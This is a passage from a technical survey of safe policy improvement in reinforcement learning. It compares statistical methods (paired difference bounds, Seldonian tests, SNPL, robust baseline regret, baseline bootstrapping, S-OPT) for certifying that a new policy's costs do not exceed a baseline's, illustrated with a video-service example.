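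Training on the difference also shifts learning toward policies that behave like the production policy, because the lower bound penalizes variance and the difference varies less when the two policies are similar. A small change to the production policy is therefore easier to certify than a large one with the same effect on cost. Jeunen and Ustimenko connect this shift toward similar policies to methods that limit how far a policy may move in one update.

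*Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) later applies the same idea to A/B tests, in which a company runs each policy on a random group of users. Jeunen points out that outcomes on which the two policies agree add noise to the test but no information about their difference. He proves that an estimator using the known action probabilities, with the best β, never has a higher variance than the usual difference between group averages. This result needs no condition like C(π) > C_b/2, because both estimators measure a difference.

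*Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (Gupta and Maji, 2026) derives the logging policy that gives the most precise estimate of the difference between two policies, which helps a designer who can still influence the logging. This policy chooses each action in proportion to the gap between the two policies' probabilities of choosing it, multiplied by a measure of how unpredictable the outcome is. In simulations, the best design matched the accuracy of an evenly split A/B test while using 39 to 51 percent as much traffic.

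In the 10,000-case example, the formula gives an even split between the two contested actions, which is what the baseline already does. If the baseline took the first action one time in ten, an even split would cut the variance of the difference from 0.045 to 0.0162, but it would expose more people to the first action before anyone had certified it.

### A test that bounds the level

The earlier test in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* bounds the level of a policy's return. Thomas and colleagues split the data between search and test, as Seldonian algorithms do, and use one fifth of the logged series for the search. During the search, the algorithm predicts whether a candidate is likely to pass by calculating the bound as if it had as many series as the test set. The chosen candidate passes if the lower bound on its return reaches the floor. The equivalent test for a cost compares an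 upper bound on C(π) with a numerical limit.

Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to compute the bound. The strictest caps very large weighted returns and applies a concentration inequality to the result, which requires no false assumption but gives a loose bound. The other two are a t-test and a bootstrap with 2,000 resamples. They compared all three on artificial data, skewed as weighted returns often are, with an allowed error rate of 5 percent. The strict bound never failed in 100,000 trials. The t-test's error rate was below 5 percent in small samples and approached it in larger ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5 percent throughout.

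The choice greatly affected how much data was needed. On a standard control problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the strict bound could certify an improvement with 900 logged series, or with 400 when cross-validation guided the search. In a version that alternates between collecting data and updating the policy, the bootstrap needed as few as 50. Every method had an error rate below 0.6 percent on this problem.

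Capping a large weighted value can only lower the estimate. This is cautious for rewards, but for harms it makes the candidate look safer than it is. To use the strict bound, the designer has to enter harm avoided instead, which is noisier when harms are rare. In the 10,000-case example, this change raises the variance of the level from 0.0525 to 0.1425.

Satija and colleagues extend the test to several objectives. In terms of cost, their version returns a policy only if, for every cost k,

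upper bound on C_k(π) ≤ μ_k,

where μ_k is the baseline's observed average for that cost. With several constraints, each bound uses δ divided by their number, so the chance that any of them fails is still at most δ.

### What the comparison with an observed average leaves out

Satija and colleagues treat μ_k as exact in their proof. They show that a policy whose true cost is above μ_k passes with probability at most δ/d, where d is the number of constraints. But they want a guarantee about the baseline's true cost C_b, which may be lower than μ_k. A policy whose true cost is between C_b and μ_k meets the tested condition even though its cost is higher than the baseline's. The proof does not bound how often this happens.

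How much this matters depends on where the average comes from. Suppose the designer of the 10,000-case example measured the baseline's cost on 10,000 earlier cases and tests a candidate on 10,000 new ones, with δ = 0.05. The candidate's true cost is slightly above the baseline's, so it should pass at most 5 percent of the time. It passes if its weighted average is at least 1.645 × 0.0023 = 0.0038 below the measured average. The errors in the two averages are independent, and the standard error of their difference is 0.0032, so the candidate passes about 12 percent of the time.

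If both averages come from the same 10,000 cases, the gap between them is a paired difference with a standard error of 0.0007. A gap of 0.0038 is then more than five standard errors, so the candidate almost never passes. More generally, when costs are 0 or 1 and each case is a single decision, any candidate at least as costly as the baseline satisfies C(π) > C_b/2. Its difference from the baseline therefore varies less than its level, and a margin sized for the level is more than wide enough. The test then respects δ, up to the normal approximation, although the published proof does not show this.

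The test's drawback is that it rejects many good policies. It computes its margin from the spread of wc, which includes all the noise from cases where the policies agree. That noise also appears in μ_k and cancels in the comparison, but the margin doesn't account for this. As a result, even the baseline would fail. All its weights are 1, so the upper bound on its cost exceeds its observed average by the margin.

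The table compares three ways to test for zero slack with 10,000 cases at δ = 0.05. The margin is how far the candidate's estimated cost must be below the baseline's observed cost of about 0.05.

| Test | Margin | Accounts for error in the baseline's cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the paired difference | 0.0012 | Yes |
| Bound on the level, against the observed average | 0.0038 | No |
| Separate bounds on both costs, each at δ/2 | 0.0088 | Yes |

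Bounding the two costs separately closes the gap in the proof but more than doubles the margin, whereas the paired bound closes the gap and reduces the margin to less than a third. The paired bound needs no additional data because the designer only has to average (w − 1)c instead of wc and compare the bound with the slack.

The multi-objective version has a second gap. Satija and colleagues build ten candidates by mixing a learned policy with the baseline in different proportions, test them all on the same data, and return the best one that passes. Their proof divides δ among the constraints but not among the candidates, so the proven bound for the procedure as they ran it is closer to 10δ. The true increase is probably well below that because the candidates resemble one another.

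Neither gap caused visible problems in the experiments. On 100 random grids, with 10 to 2,000 logged series and δ = 0.1, the failure rate of this test stayed below δ. Satija and colleagues used the t-test there because the strict bound led to very conservative policies. They combined it with an estimator that also uses a model, so the margins in the table do not apply exactly to their experiments. Still, one would expect a low failure rate from a test that ignores so much cancellation and returns the baseline when nothing passes.

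### SNPL: a paired bound and one dataset for learning and testing

Cho and colleagues bound the difference directly. Their method, SNPL (safe noisy policy learning), computes for each logged case the candidate's weighted outcome minus a multiple of the baseline's weighted outcome. The multiple is 1 + τ, where τ is the tolerated proportional change (τ replaces the earlier w, which here stands for the importance weight). If D̂ is the average of these differences over n cases and σ̂ is their standard deviation, the lower bound for an outcome that should stay high is

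D̂ − σ̂ √(2L/n) − 3RL/n, with L = ln( 3ms / 2δ ).

Here m is the number of policies under test, s is the number of guardrails, and R is the range of the differences. The policy passes if the bound is above zero for every guardrail. Because σ̂ measures the spread of the differences, pairing tightens the bound, and the bound also covers the uncertainty in the baseline's value.

With a proportional tolerance, the cancellation is only partial. If both policies would treat a case identically, the case contributes −τ times its weighted outcome rather than zero. In the 10,000-case example, allowing cost to grow by 4 percent (from 0.05 to 0.052) raises the variance only from 0.005 to 0.0051. Allowing it to grow by 50 percent raises the variance to 0.017, which is still a third of the variance of the cost level, and the slack is then large as well.

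The quantity L grows with the number of candidates. For two guardrails and δ = 0.1, it is 3.4 for a single policy and 11.4 for 2,949 policies, which makes the main term of the bound 1.8 times as wide. A designer can avoid this by splitting the data, as Thomas and colleagues do, but then only part of the data is available for the test. Cho and colleagues keep all the data for both purposes by adding noise to the selection:

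1. For each policy, the algorithm computes the lowest of its bounds across the guardrails.
2. It adds random noise to that bound and to the threshold of zero, and keeps the policy if its noisy bound is above the noisy threshold. It stops once it has kept a preset number of policies.
3. It recomputes the bounds for the policies it kept, at a slightly stricter failure probability.
4. Among those that pass, it returns the one with the best estimated result on the main goal. If none passes, it returns the baseline.

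Because of the noise, replacing one case changes the probability of any given selection by a factor of at most e^ε, a condition that comes from research on data privacy. The selection therefore cannot closely fit the chance features of individual cases, so the same data can be used for the test after a small correction. With the setting used in the experiments, the correction lowers the failure probability used in the test from 0.1 to about 0.08.

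*Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026) reuses data differently. For each case t, its method learns a policy from the first t − 1 cases and uses case t to estimate how much that policy differs from a reference policy. The method uses every case after the first few for both learning and testing, but never tests a policy on a case it was learned from.

Cho and colleagues tried SNPL on a randomized trial of text messages at a large technology company. Each user was equally likely to receive either of two treatments, and the trial recorded the cost of sending messages and whether the user stayed active. They used most of the roughly 1.2 million records to build 2,949 candidate policies and kept about 13,000 for selection and testing. A new policy had to improve retention and could raise the cost of messages by at most half, with a failure probability of 0.1.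 The method used an upper bound on the cost, so the cost didn't have to be recoded as a benefit.

The effects were small compared with the noise. For some policies, the estimated distance from a constraint was less than a hundredth of its standard error. Cho and colleagues drew samples of various sizes from the 13,000 records, ran each method 300 times, and counted how often it returned a policy other than the baseline. SNPL did so up to 300 percent more often than the other methods, which either split the data or divided the failure probability among all 2,949 policies. Its average gain in retention was up to 150 percent higher.

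These results are evidence about reusing data, not about pairing, because the competing methods used the same paired bounds. Cho and colleagues also checked the policies against "true" effects that were themselves estimates, since nobody deployed the policies.

The ranking reversed on an artificial problem with clearer effects. With 2,500 candidates and 1,000 cases, SNPL returned a new policy in 20 percent of runs, compared with 54 percent for dividing the failure probability among all candidates and 51 percent for searching on a quarter of the data and testing on the rest. The data split also produced about twice SNPL's average gain. With 500 candidates, SNPL's rate fell to 19 percent, while dividing the failure probability rose to 63 percent. No method returned a policy that broke a constraint. A designer with few candidates, or with effects that stand out from the noise, is therefore likely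 to do better with a paired bound and one of these simpler procedures.

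## Certificates from an estimated model: which errors cancel

Importance weights multiply across decisions, so certificates from reweighted logs need very large datasets when a policy makes many decisions in a row. A model estimated from counts avoids this multiplication, but if its probability for one transition is too low, it also underestimates how often a policy reaches the states beyond that transition. Some of these errors change the estimated costs of the candidate and the baseline by the same amount, so they cancel when the two are compared, but others remain.

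### The models that fit the logs

To get a guarantee, a designer has to consider every model that the logs leave plausible, not only the one that fits best. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, define this set by how far a model's transition probabilities may lie from the estimates P̂. A model P belongs to the set if, for every state x and action a,

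Σ | P(x′ | x, a) − P̂(x′ | x, a) | ≤ e(x, a),

where the sum runs over all next states x′. The allowed error is

e(x, a) = √( 2 ln( |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ ) / N(x, a) ),

with |X| states, |A| actions and N(x, a) logged visits. The true environment then lies in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. Simão and colleagues add a limit on the error in each reward, and a designer can treat costs the same way.

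Suppose the video service has only two states, one for visitors who come back within a week and one for those who don't, and sets δ to 0.05. New videos have 200 records, which gives an allowed error of 0.24. This error splits evenly between the two next states, so the estimated probability of 0.85 that a visitor comes back could be off by 0.12 in either direction. For familiar videos, which have 800 records, the estimate could be off by 0.06. If the logs contain no record of an action, they are compatible with any transition probabilities for that action.

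### One model for both policies, or one for each

Write C_M(π) for the cost of policy π in model M. One way to certify a baseline-relative constraint is to find the model in which the candidate does worst compared with the baseline, and to require

max over M of [ C_M(π) − C_M(π_b) ] ≤ ζ.

Both policies face the same model here. The alternative is to compute the candidate's highest cost and the baseline's lowest cost separately:

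max over M of C_M(π) − min over M of C_M(π_b) ≤ ζ.

Either condition is enough if the true environment is in the set. But the separate comparison can evaluate the two policies under different models, even though only one environment exists, so its result is never smaller than that of the shared-model comparison.

For example, suppose every visitor to the video service starts on a home page, which the logs cover well. The baseline draws 0.03 complaints per visitor there and the candidate draws 0.02. Half of the visitors then go to a new section, where both policies behave identically. The logs contain few visits to that section, so they are compatible with complaint rates there from 0.02 to 0.14.

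| Complaint rate in the new section | Baseline's cost | Candidate's cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.030 | −0.010 |
| 0.14 | 0.100 | 0.090 | −0.010 |

The candidate lowers the cost by 0.01 in every compatible model, so the shared-model comparison certifies the constraint with no slack. The separate comparison uses the candidate's highest cost, 0.090, and the baseline's lowest, 0.040, so it cannot rule out a rise of 0.05. It would even reject the baseline as a replacement for itself, because the baseline's highest cost, 0.100, is more than 0.040.

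The cancellation does not help with a fixed limit, which is compared only with the candidate's highest cost. That cost is 0.090, above the limit of 0.060, so the service would need more records from the new section, even though the candidate changes nothing there.

The errors cancel completely only if both policies reach the poorly logged section equally often. If the candidate sent 60 percent of visitors there instead of 50, its cost would be between 0.032 and 0.104. The difference from the baseline would be between −0.008 and +0.004, so the service could no longer certify zero slack. Most of the uncertainty would still cancel, because it would affect the difference only through the additional 10 percent of visitors.

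Petrik and colleagues give an example with the same structure, using return. The candidate earns 1 more than the baseline at a well-understood first step, and both policies then take the same gamble. Depending on the model, the candidate's return is 11 or −9 and the baseline's is 10 or −10. A separate comparison sets the candidate's worst return against the baseline's best, and rejects the candidate because −9 is less than 10, even though the candidate earns 1 more than the baseline under either model.

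### Robust baseline regret

Petrik and colleagues turn the shared-model comparison into an objective for learning. With ρ(π, M) for the return of π in model M, they look for the policy that maximizes

min over M of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ].

The quantity in brackets is the gain over the baseline, or negative regret relative to it. The baseline's gain over itself is zero in every model, so its score is zero and the best score is never negative. A policy with the best score therefore does at least as well as the baseline whenever the true environment is in the set. Maximizing this score can keep the baseline's choices in states where the model is poor and change them elsewhere, whereas a test accepts or rejects a whole candidate policy.

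Sometimes the best policy has to randomize. In another of their examples, one action gains 1 in the first of two compatible models and nothing in the second, while another action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing each half the time guarantees a gain of 0.5.

Petrik and colleagues also bound how far the solution can fall short of the optimal policy. Their bound depends on the average model error in the states that the optimal policy and the baseline visit. For a policy simply optimized in the estimated model, the corresponding bound depends on the largest error over all state-action pairs.

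The drawback is that the shared-model problem is NP-hard, as Petrik and colleagues prove, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. Even finding the worst model for one given candidate is NP-hard. If only the candidate's return mattered, a program could find the worst transitions state by state, working backward from later states. In the shared-model problem, each choice of transitions affects both policies, so the program has to find a single model that is bad for the candidate and good for the baseline.

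The problem becomes easy if the designer knows exactly what follows each of the baseline's actions. The baseline then has the same return in every compatible model, so the designer only has to maximize the candidate's worst return. Petrik and colleagues base their approximate algorithm on this case, setting the allowed error to zero for the action the baseline takes in each state and leaving the other allowed errors unchanged. They argue that the logs usually contain many records of the baseline's actions, and that errors in those transitions tend to affect both policies alike. Both arguments are plausible, but the smaller set of models may exclude the true environment, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

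Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes of Microsoft, who developed baseline bootstrapping, raise a more serious objection. If the baseline takes each action some of the time, the approximation sets every error to zero, and the designer must again trust the estimated model. But a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state leaves no records of the alternatives. They also note that the algorithm needs an additional safety test to keep its guarantee, and that this test failed every time in their experiments.

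Petrik and colleagues tested the approximation on two simulated problems, one of them a 36-state grid representing customers using a website. The approximate algorithm improved on the baseline even with few samples, when a policy optimized in the estimated model could do much worse. However, a uniformly random policy had collected the data, so the data covered the baseline's actions no better than any others.

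The other problem was buying and selling electricity with a battery. The battery's physics was known, and the learner had to estimate only the transitions between ten price levels, which do not depend on the policy. The approximate algorithm did best in most cases. The published results average 40 runs for the grid and 5 for the battery, so they show typical gains but not how often the method returns a policy worse than the baseline.

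### Copying the baseline where records are scarce

Baseline bootstrapping avoids the hard optimization by limiting which policies the learner may consider. The designer chooses a threshold n, and the algorithm then works as follows:

1. It counts the logged visits to each state-action pair and marks the pairs with fewer than n.
2. For each marked pair, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action.
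3. In each state, the remaining probability goes to whichever unmarked action has the highest value in the estimated model.
4. The algorithm evaluates the resulting policy in the model and repeats step 3 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the video service can also show live broadcasts. In one state, the logs record 75 familiar videos, 20 new ones and 5 broadcasts, and the baseline chooses them with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. With a threshold of 10, broadcasts keep their probability of 0.05. The other 0.95 goes entirely to familiar videos or entirely to new ones, depending on the model's estimates.

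This restriction uses the same cancellation as the shared-model comparison, because both policies act alike where the model may be badly wrong. The theory assumes that the baseline produced the logs. This helps because the baseline made the decisions that followed each logged visit to an unmarked pair, so the logs contain examples of what happens when a policy takes the pair's action and then behaves like the baseline.

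The Microsoft researchers prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's return is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) √( (2/n) ln( 2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ ) ) − G.

- V is the largest return, positive or negative, that any policy can have. It sets the scale of the possible loss.
- 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which the discounted return extends. With γ = 0.95 it is 20.
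- The square root bounds the model's error for a pair with n visits. Halving the error takes four times as many visits.
- |X||A| is the number of state-action pairs for which the error bound has to hold simultaneously.
- 2^|X| counts the possible sets of next states. The bound on the total error has to hold for each of these sets.
- G is the new policy's gain over the baseline in the estimated model. A large estimated gain compensates for some of the possible error.

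### How much data the bound needs

Consider an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and δ = 0.1. The designer will accept a loss of 10 percent of the maximum value, so ζ = 0.1V. Before learning, the designer does not know the estimated gain and sets G to zero. Solving for the threshold gives

n = 32V² ln( 2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ ) / ( ζ² (1 − γ)² ) = 1.28 million × 78.3,

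or about 100 million visits to each pair for which the policy may depart from the baseline. If the baseline reached such a pair once in a thousand steps, the logs would have to cover 100 billion steps. The table shows how the requirement responds to one change at a time.

| Change to the example | Visits needed per pair |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million |
| δ of 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 103 million |
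| 50 states instead of 100 | 55 million |
| Tolerated loss of 20% instead of 10% | 25 million |
| Discount factor of 0.90 instead of 0.95 | 25 million |
| Estimated gain of 10% of the maximum value | 25 million |

Choosing a much smaller failure probability barely increases the amount of data needed. The tolerance and the discount factor affect it far more because both enter as squares. Even so, when V is fixed, the amount of data needed grows only with the square of the effective number of steps, whereas it can grow exponentially with importance sampling.

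If nobody logged the baseline's action probabilities, the designer can estimate them from the logs. Simão and colleagues prove that the possible loss then grows by

(2R / (1 − γ)) √( (3 |X| |A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2m ),

where R is the largest reward per step, m is the number of logged series, and δ′ is an extra failure probability that counts twice. In the 100-state example, with R = 0.05V and δ′ = 0.05, about 240,000 series bring this extra loss down to 10 percent of the maximum value. Learning what the baseline does is therefore cheap compared with learning what follows each alternative action.

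Designers don't use the theoretical threshold in practice. The Microsoft researchers treated n as a setting to tune and used values such as 5, 10 and 20. In one experiment, they ran their method 100,000 times on a grid of 25 states, where reaching the goal is worth 1 and no policy can earn more. With n = 20 and δ = 0.1, the formula allows a loss of about 126, so the theorem provides no protection at that setting.

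The policies were still reliable. In the worst 1 percent of runs, bootstrapped policies did at least as well as the baseline on average, except for small losses at low thresholds with only ten logged series. A policy optimized freely in the estimated model sometimes failed badly, even with large datasets. A variant that can lower but not raise the probability of a poorly recorded action did even better on the grid, but the researchers have no safety proof for it. These results show that copying the baseline is a good precaution, but they don't certify a policy for a new environment.

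Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues tested the guarantees in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022). In their task, which has 25 states and 5 actions, a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall but starts again if it goes over. The baseline policy's return was 29.5, and they wanted to guarantee a loss of at most 8 with δ = 0.05. They calculated that bootstrapping would need 1,832,114 visits to each state-action pair. The formula gives about 2.07 million for that δ, and their number corresponds to δ = 0.95. With either threshold, the method would return the baseline policy on any dataset of reasonable size, so they left it out of the experiment.

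They tested two other methods. The first is a version of soft bootstrapping that corrects an error in the original's safety proof. It limits how much the policy may change at each state-action pair according to the uncertainty there. They ran it with Hoeffding's inequality and with a bound that uses the observed variance. The second method, DUIPI, estimates the variance of each action's value and favors actions with low variance. With either bound, the corrected soft bootstrapping guaranteed a return of 21.5 at every dataset size, while DUIPI's guarantee rose with the amount of data. The table gives the average return in the worst 1 percent of 10,000 runs, and DUIPI's guarantee in the last column.

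| Logged steps | Soft, Hoeffding | Soft, observed variance | DUIPI | Return guaranteed by DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1 million | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

As with reweighted logs, bounds that use the observed variance are tighter for the same data. DUIPI's guarantee is also the only one that exceeds the baseline's return. But DUIPI assumes that action values are normally distributed and ignores correlations between their errors, so its certificate is only approximate in the Seldonian sense. None of the guarantees failed in any run, which Scholl and colleagues take as a sign that they may be too loose.

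Later research reduced the data requirement in two ways. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) improves the bound without changing the algorithm. Its proof breaks each transition into a series of yes-or-no questions (is the next state the first one on a list and, if not, is it the second?) instead of estimating the probabilities of all next states at once. Each question has only two answers, so the factor 2^|X| disappears and the logarithm becomes ln( 8 |X|² |A|² / δ ).

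In the 100-state example, this lowers the threshold from 100 million to about 21 million visits. With 1,000 states, the threshold falls from about 900 million to 27 million. A refinement based on the beta distribution lowers it further, but Wienhöft and colleagues report that 100 states still require more than 10 million visits per pair, which they call infeasible in practice.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) makes better use of the records by pooling counts from state-action pairs that the designer knows share the same unknown probabilities. Many environments have such pairs. On an icy grid, for instance, a robot may be equally likely to slip on every square. If a hundred pairs share the same probabilities and are visited equally often, each needs only a hundredth of the threshold number of visits. The method also discards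 actions whose best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees, which requires no data.

In tests on five environments, pooling and discarding each reduced the data needed for an improvement by a factor of about 100 in some of them. Neither helped in every environment, since some have no shared probabilities and others have no actions to discard. The tests used thresholds of only 200 and 1,000 visits. At δ = 0.05, the guaranteed limit on the loss in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors was 41 with the lower threshold and 19 with the higher one. With pooling, a wrong estimate affects many pairs at once, and in some environments the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary bootstrapping. Raising the threshold reduced this effect.

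The guarantee still requires a substantial amount of data, according to Galesloot and colleagues (2026), who use models with an interval for each probability as shields against unsafe actions. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) point out in *Deep SPI* that most of these guarantees also apply only to problems with a finite number of states.

### Do differences suffice over many steps?

For single decisions, a designer can certify a baseline-relative constraint by estimating only the cost difference, which often takes far less data than estimating the cost level. In *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) study a learner that must pick a policy from a given set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's return must be within ε of the best in the set. They prove that estimating differences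 suffices for single decisions, apart from lower-order terms, but not for several decisions in a row.

In their counterexample, each episode has two steps. It starts in state s₁, where three actions are available, and moves to s₂, s₃ or s₄. Policy 1 always takes action a₁. Policy 2 takes a₁ in s₁ and s₂ but a₂ in s₃ and s₄. Each policy reaches s₃ or s₄ with probability at most 3ε, so the two policies almost always behave identically.

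Narang and colleagues measure the difficulty by squaring the probability that a policy reaches a given state and chooses a given action there, dividing by how often the data-collecting policy does the same, and summing over all states and actions. The gap between the policies is of order ε here, and dividing the sum by the square of this gap indicates how many episodes the learner needs. For a single policy's return, the sum at the second step is at least 1. For the difference between the two policies, it is at most 15ε², because s₂ drops out and the learner can concentrate on s₃ and s₄. The estimated number of episodes therefore falls from order 1/ε² to a constant of at most 15.

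The constant is too optimistic. Policy 1 takes the better action in s₃, and policy 2 takes the better one in s₄. Which policy is better overall depends on how often an episode reaches each state, which depends on the first step, where the policies are identical. The learner therefore has to estimate the first-step transitions, which a comparison of the two policies' actions would leave out. Narang and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least (1/ε) ln(1/(2.4δ)) episodes on average. The table evaluates the three rates at δ = 0.05 and omits constants in the first and last columns.

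| ε | From differences alone | Proven minimum | From levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32 | 212 | about 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 2,120 | about 2 million |

Their remedy is to learn how one reference policy behaves and then estimate only how each other policy deviates from it. The additional data needed depends on how much the policies disagree in the states that the reference policy visits. In the example, they disagree in at most a fraction 3ε of episodes, so the amount is of order 3ε/ε² = 3/ε, or 300 for ε = 0.01. This is close to the proven minimum, but the general theorem also includes a term that grows as 1/ε^(5/3), so it does not prove that their algorithm reaches the minimum here.

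These results carry over to fixed logs only by analogy, because the learner in this setting chooses which data to collect. It can spend most of its episodes steering toward s₃ and s₄, while a designer with fixed logs has only the baseline's visits to those states. If the baseline never took a₂ there, no estimator can make up for the missing records.

The analogy is still useful because the baseline is a natural reference policy. It produced the logs, so they already show how often it reaches each state. Suppose the baseline chooses evenly between a₁ and a₂ in s₃ and s₄, and the candidate always takes a₁. The paired estimate from reweighted logs then has variance at most 3ε per episode, since only episodes that reach these two states contribute. It needs on the order of 3/ε episodes, the same as learning the reference policy. Pairing therefore helps over several steps, although by less than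 the differences alone would suggest.

Accepting a small bias can lower the variance further. *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies experiments in which a company applies a change to customers at random and each customer's action affects later customers. For example, if a change persuades more people to book rental homes, fewer homes are left for later customers. Comparing customers with and without the change ignores this effect. Unbiased estimates from reweighting can account for it, but in the paper's rental example their variance grows exponentially with the number of homes.

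Farias and colleagues instead compare the long-run values of the two actions under the policy that ran during the experiment. If the change shifts the transition probabilities by a small amount h, the bias of this estimate is of order h². Their simplest case has a single home. If arrival and departure rates are equal and the change raises the booking probability from 50 to 52 percent, their formulas imply that the simple comparison overstates the effect by about half, while the long-run comparison is off by about 0.7 percent of the effect. For a certificate, the designer would also have to bound this bias and subtract the bound from the slack, because a confidence interval covers only random error.

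## Multi-objective baseline bootstrapping in detail

Baseline bootstrapping as described so far protects a single return. The video service has two to protect, because it wants more completed videos without more complaints. Satija and colleagues extend the method to any number of rewards and costs with an algorithm called S-OPT. The user supplies the logs, the baseline's action probabilities, a failure probability δ, a weight for each objective, and a number ε that limits how far the new policy may move from the baseline.

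### Why weights alone do not protect each objective

The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest weighted sum of returns, counting a cost as a negative reward, so the weights determine how it trades one objective against another. Satija and colleagues reject applying the safety constraint to this sum as well. That would turn the problem back into one with a single objective, and a large gain in one of the original objectives could hide a loss in another.

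Suppose the service has logged 10,000 visits in one state, and what it shows there does not affect later visits.

| Action | Baseline probability | Logged visits | Completed videos per visit | Complaints per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar video | 0.75 | 7,500 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| New video | 0.20 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Live broadcast | 0.05 | 500 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

If completed videos and complaints both have a weight of 1, a new video scores 0.80 − 0.06 = 0.74, more than either alternative. A policy that always shows new videos raises the weighted sum from about 0.62 to 0.74, so it passes a constraint on the sum even though it more than doubles complaints, from 0.0275 to 0.06 per visit.

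A weight above 1.6 on complaints would make live broadcasts the best choice and avoid the problem. But the user would need to know the complaint rates to find that weight, and the logs contain few broadcasts. Satija and colleagues report that weights under which every method is safe are generally hard to find.

### Two constraints in every state

S-OPT constrains each objective separately and treats the weights only as a goal. It works as follows:

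1. It estimates one model of the environment from the counts, with a separate average reward for each objective.
2. For every state-action pair it computes the error term e(x, a) from the previous section, with an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm.

3. For every pair and every objective k it computes the *advantage* Adv_k(x, a). This is the change in that objective, according to the model, if the baseline took action a once in state x and then continued as usual.
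4. In each state it chooses the action probabilities π(a | x) that maximize the weighted value in the model, subject to two constraints:

   Σ e(x, a) | π(a | x) − π_b(a | x) | ≤ ε, and

   Σ π(a | x) Adv_k(x, a) ≥ 0 for every objective k,

   where both sums run over the actions.
5. It evaluates the new policy in the model and repeats step 4 with the updated values.

The constraint with ε sets a budget for moving probability between actions. Moves between well-recorded actions use little of it, and moves to or from a poorly recorded action use a lot. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced this budget as an alternative to the hard rule of copying the baseline for state-action pairs with fewer visits than a threshold. The hard rule is the special case in which the error term is infinite for pairs below the threshold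 and ε/2 for all others.

Satija and colleagues added the advantage constraints. With one objective, a policy that maximizes the return in the model does at least as well there as the baseline. Maximizing a weighted sum of several objectives doesn't ensure this for each objective.

If the video service has ten states and δ is 0.05, the error terms are 0.061 for familiar videos, 0.118 for new ones and 0.237 for broadcasts. With ε = 0.02, the service could move 11 percentage points of probability from familiar to new videos, or 6.7 points from familiar videos to broadcasts. The table shows how each constraint affects the policy.

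| | Baseline | Weights only | With the budget | With budget and advantage constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar video | 0.750 | 0 | 0.639 | 0.677 |
| New video | 0.200 | 1 | 0.311 | 0.215 |
| Live broadcast | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.108 |
| Completed per visit | 0.646 | 0.800 | 0.668 | 0.656 |
| Complaints per visit | 0.0275 | 0.0600 | 0.0320 | 0.0275 |

The budget alone slows the shift toward new videos but still allows complaints to rise. With the advantage constraints, the service can show slightly more new videos only if it also shows more broadcasts, whose lower complaint rate offsets the added complaints. Completed videos rise by about 1 point instead of 2, and estimated complaints stay level.

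Step 4 is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Nadjahi and colleagues remove the nonlinear absolute values by adding one auxiliary variable per action, which must be at least as large as the change in either direction. The program always has a solution because the baseline satisfies every constraint. On a grid of 100 cells, S-OPT took about 5 seconds, compared with 3 for a learner that only maximized the weighted sum.

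### What the state-by-state constraints rule out

The stated goal is that no objective's total from the starting state should be worse than under the baseline by more than the slack. The advantage constraints are stricter because they apply in every state.

S-OPT therefore cannot accept a little more harm in one state in return for much less in another. Suppose a candidate would draw 0.02 fewer complaints per visit in the morning and 0.005 more in the evening. If half of all visits fall in each period, complaints would drop by 0.0075 per visit overall, which meets the goal, but S-OPT would still reject the evening change.

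S-OPT can also miss changes that only work together, because the advantage of an action assumes that the baseline makes all later decisions. For example, sending visitors to a new section of the site may look harmful because the baseline chooses poor videos there, even though it could reduce complaints if the new policy also chose better videos in that section. S-OPT can improve the choices inside the section, but however much data it has, it can't send more visitors there unless some other action in the same state offsets the harm this would cause under the baseline.

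Nadjahi and colleagues call the condition strong and warn that it leads to conservative policies. On random problems with 50 states, they tested versions of the soft method that take only one improvement step from the baseline, which is enough to satisfy the condition when there is a single objective. These versions were no safer than the full method and performed worse on larger datasets. Scholl and colleagues later added an explicit advantage constraint to the full method and found that average performance dropped only slightly.

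### The guarantee

Satija and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy satisfies

value of π in state x ≥ value of π_b in state x − ε v_max / (1 − γ)

for every objective and in every state, where v_max is the largest value that any policy can have. For a cost, this is a baseline-relative constraint with a slack of ε v_max/(1 − γ). The user does not choose the slack directly but can set ε to the desired slack times (1 − γ)/v_max. They add that the same reasoning can support a fixed limit.

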